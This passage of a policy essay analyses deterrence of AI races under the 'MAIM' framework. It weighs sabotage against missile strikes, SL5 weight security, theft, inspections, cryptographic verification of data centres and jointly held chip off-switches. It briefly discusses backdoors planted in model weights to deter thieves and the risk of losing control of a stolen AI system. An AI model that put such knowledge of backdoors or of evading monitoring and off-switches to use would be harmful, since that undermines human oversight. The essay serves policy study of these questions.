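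The follower may also be more willing to strike. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might accept an exchange of attacks in which it "trades its rook for an opponent's queen". A threat to sabotage Chinese AI in return might therefore do little to protect a more valuable American project. The United States would have to threaten something else China valued, and China might doubt that it would escalate that way.

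China might not want to strike if it expected to keep up by copying. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, then get the results through espionage and put them to use faster. Attacks on American AI would then be counterproductive. American hardening would still hurt China by cutting off its supply of ideas, and could give it a reason to attack. However, Delaney notes that China might lack the computing power to compete even with copies of the same models.

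A country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, can gain from sabotaging the leading projects and, unlike either leader, has no comparable project for anyone to sabotage in return. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since Russia cannot otherwise compete.

That gives the United States reasons both to harden and to hesitate. If China and Russia each had an independent 10% chance of stopping an American breakout, the combined chance would be 19%, enough to discourage it in the original game. But Russia might also sabotage an American project that had stayed exposed as agreed. If it had a 20% chance of disabling the project and leaving the United States with 0, staying exposed would be worth 2.4 instead of 3. Preventing a breakout would now require about a 27% chance of punishment.

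An agreement between the United States and China would not solve this, because both would remain open to attack by Russia, a nuclear power that had given up nothing. Since Russia has little AI to protect, the other two would have to offer it something else in return for restraint, such as a guaranteed share of AI's benefits.

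## Whether weights can be guarded while facilities stay open to attack

Much of the trouble with mutual exposure comes from weak computer security, which lets in thieves and embarrasses officials, and which each state could quietly fix. A government could instead try to protect its model weights against everyone, including the rival great power, while leaving its data centres and their power supplies where the rival could destroy them.

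No published proposal appears to combine guarded weights with facilities left open to attack, so what follows is a reconstruction from ideas put forward separately. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify large data centres, and security specialists have begun to work out what it would take to stop a great power from getting the weights.

### Four combinations

| | Rival can destroy the data centres | Rival cannot destroy the data centres |
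|---|---|---|
| **Rival can steal the weights** | Today's laboratories; MAIM's preferred state | A buried or shielded data centre with weak computer security |
| **Nobody can steal the weights** | The compromise | Full lockdown |

Today's laboratories are vulnerable to a great power, as MAIM's proponents want them to be. The proponents also want protection against terrorists and insiders, which many laboratories may still lack. Nobody recommends a shielded data centre with weak computer security, but the United States could end up with one if Golden Dome worked and the companies stayed careless.

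Whether a rival can destroy a data centre depends on policy as well as physical defences. A government that promised massive retaliation for any strike would move from the compromise towards full lockdown without building anything. The compromise therefore also requires governments to moderate their threats of retaliation.

### Whether the two kinds of protection can be separated

In March 2026 the industry task force working towards SL5 released a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft has one set of building requirements for developers worried mainly about theft of weights and encryption keys, and another for developers also worried about sabotage and theft of research ideas. Somebody who wanted to guard weights while leaving facilities open to attack could start from the first set.

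In the draft, the weights stay in an "enclave", a group of machines inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and approved code can run there. The enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave, in case every other defence fails. For example, if a model fills two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 230 days to copy it.

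Each enclave has to stay within a single facility, and anything too large for the outgoing link must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. The rule helps the compromise, because keeping a project in one place to protect it from thieves also makes it easier to hit with a missile. It also makes full lockdown harder to achieve, since dispersing a project is the usual alternative to burying it. The draft leaves open whether long-distance connections could be secure enough to relax the rule.

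### What the rival loses

The measures that stop thieves also stop most spies and saboteurs. An intruder who cannot reach the enclave cannot copy or corrupt the weights. The draft also requires developers to screen outside data for hidden attacks and to have staff work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. These measures would remove much of the lower end of the escalation ladder, where a worried government can spy or carry out minor covert sabotage.

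Delaney advises against SL5, arguing that a rival without the option of cyberattacks or sabotage has more reason to use missiles. *Against racing to AGI* likewise warns that the risk of nuclear escalation rises if rivals cannot do enough damage by those means.

A reader of Delaney's essay argued that if China sabotaged an American project, American officials who wanted revenge could sabotage a Chinese one, which would be easier to defend politically than a wider conflict. In the reader's view, neither country would have that option if both had secured their networks.

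Some mild options would remain. The compromise leaves power supplies within reach, so a rival could still try to shut down a power plant through a cyberattack, though this would be an open attack. The rival could also watch construction and power use by satellite, but neither would show what the computers were doing. If developers guarded only against theft of weights, spies might still learn something from research ideas.

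To test Delaney's argument, suppose a government puts the harm of being dominated at 100. Covert sabotage would stop the rival's project at a harm to the government of 5, and an open strike would stop it at a harm of 60, mostly through the risk of retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the government sees more than a 5% chance that the project is a bid for dominance, but a strike is worthwhile only if it sees more than a 60% chance.

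If sabotage becomes impossible, a government that sees a 30% chance that a rival is racing will do nothing. Delaney's argument is therefore weaker for governments that are merely suspicious, and good security would spare some harmless projects from attack. It would also give a state that really was racing much more time. A government that puts the chance at 70% would now strike openly, and without spies it might never learn that it was wrong.

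The timing makes this worse, because rivals would lose their view of the project just as an intelligence recursion became possible. Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 standard mainly for laboratories approaching fully automated AI research, and they want a laboratory to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

### Whether theft keeps the peace

Khoja replies to Wildeford and Delaney that theft narrows the gap between rivals, which suggests another drawback of guarding the weights. Delaney describes how theft might do this during a recursion. If the follower could keep stealing weights until late in the process, the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, and the follower would have no need to attack.

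The prospect of theft could also discourage racing, since a state gains less from building a model that its rival will soon have. But a copy narrows the gap only if the thief has enough computing power to use it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or about 5.5%. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Even if China secretly owned all of those, its share would be only about 22%.

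China's national share may understate what it could do with one stolen model, because it could concentrate its chips on a single project. Suppose that China used half of its 1.12 million chips to compete with an American project that had two million, that all the chips were equally fast, and that research speed was proportional to their number. China would then work at 28% of the American speed. A theft would close the gap at first, but a year later China would be more than eight months behind. If speed rose only with the square root of the number of chips, the gap after a year would still be nearly six months.

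Theft therefore reassures a weaker state only if it can steal repeatedly, and more often as research speeds up. It would reassure a country with very few chips, such as Russia, even less. Such a country would probably value being able to sabotage a model more than being able to steal one, since destroying a model doesn't require a supercomputer.

One idea in the original MAIM proposal would undermine this benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief who used the model might expose itself to attack. That might deter thieves, but a government that could not trust its stolen copy would get little reassurance from it.

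Stolen weights can also start a second race, because a follower with a copy of an automated researcher could begin its own recursion with less understanding of the model than its builders have. Theft might then make it less likely that one country dominates but more likely that someone loses control of an AI system. Khoja's argument is a reasonable objection to perfect security, but it does not by itself justify leaving the weights exposed.

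### Agreed inspection

If the compromise removes spying and covert sabotage, governments will need other ways to learn about a project and to stop it without violence. Inspections could provide some of that information. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty ways of overseeing AI chips and judged physical inspection ready for use. Its main limitation is that visits take a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established, but notes that such methods are meant to detect violations and can't enforce the rules on their own.

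Inspectors also have to know where to go. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. That is adequate as long as a recursion needs a very large data centre, but leaves a serious gap if better algorithms mean a smaller site is enough.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, which governments could set up with relatively little preparation. Nobody knows how well these would work against a state that chose loyal staff and coached them. Baker and colleagues also rely on national intelligence agencies, whose work SL5 security would make much harder.

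### Verification that reveals no secrets

A human inspector who learns enough to judge a project may also learn enough to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this with AI inspectors, an idea they call speculative. Others have worked on devices that could help show whether an owner is complying without revealing the owner's secrets.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for equipment that would record short digital fingerprints of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later choose fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The inspectors would never see the data. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

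The design has not yet been built, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It also has a weakness for MAIM, because the equipment makes it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work but does not directly prevent the work. A recursion might run for months before anyone needed to send out the results.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes data centres with no outside connection that release only brief, verifiable statements of compliance. This would suit the compromise well, because a state could keep thieves out of a site and still show its rival that the site complies. But it would require special hardware attached to the chips and would reveal nothing about data centres without that hardware. Ansari thinks this kind of verification still needs research and development,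 and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most technical monitoring until research advances much further.

### A jointly held off-switch

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch as the cooperative counterpart of sabotage but give no design. The simplest version is to unplug the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that others could probably confirm this from outside using power use or thermal images. But the owner controls the building and could plug it back in.

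Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building off-switches into AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits that stopped it from working unless it regularly received a new digital licence. Even 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Issuing a licence could require several parties' approval. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could disable the other's project by refusing, without using spies or explosives.

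Petrie designed the switch mainly to resist a secret private group with about $1 billion. MAIM is about governments, and a government that openly tried to unlock chips in its own possession would be much harder to resist. The switch also creates a political problem, because a country that could stop its rival's chips might threaten to do so over tariffs or Taiwan.

Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several governments jointly authorise training runs, and rated the idea speculative. Off-switches inside chips are closer, but still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, that puts widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. The SL5 task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. If both schedules held, for several years inspectors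 could tell a government that its rival was cheating, but the government would have no gentle way to stop it.

### How the compromise fares against the main objections

The compromise works best against theft. In the illustrative calculation of theft by third parties, the chance of a leak was 12% with strong security against everyone, 18% under MAIM's ideal arrangement, and 46% with weak security against everyone.

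Officials would also find this policy easier to accept. They could tell voters that they were protecting American technology from China, and the policy would more closely resemble the 1972 treaty, which left cities exposed while both sides guarded their warheads. But it would be expensive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies cannot reach SL5 without the government, partly because they would be paying for protection that mostly benefits the rest of society. A government that had spent heavily to keep spies out of a data centre might also struggle to explain why it had left the building open to missiles.

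The reward for hardening first would shrink but not disappear. Both states could improve their computer security, the hardest kind of hardening to detect, without breaking any agreement. Only underground construction, which is slow and visible, would still be restricted. But the first state to secure its networks could, for a time, spy on its rival without being spied on. The two governments could try to move at the same pace, but each would have trouble checking the other's progress.

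The compromise does worst on deterrence. In the earlier example, a project cost 1 unit and brought 20 units of further harm if a rival stopped it. Sabotage that worked 90% of the time made racing worthwhile only for a prize above 190 units. Suppose the rival now has only missiles, which would also work 90% of the time, and the racing state sees a one in five chance that the rival would use them. The chance of losing the project falls to 18%, and a prize of about 6 units is enough to make racing worthwhile. Inspections would do little to change this, because knowing more about a project does not make it much safer to bomb a nuclear power. A working off-switch could restore the deterrent if the racing state could not override it.
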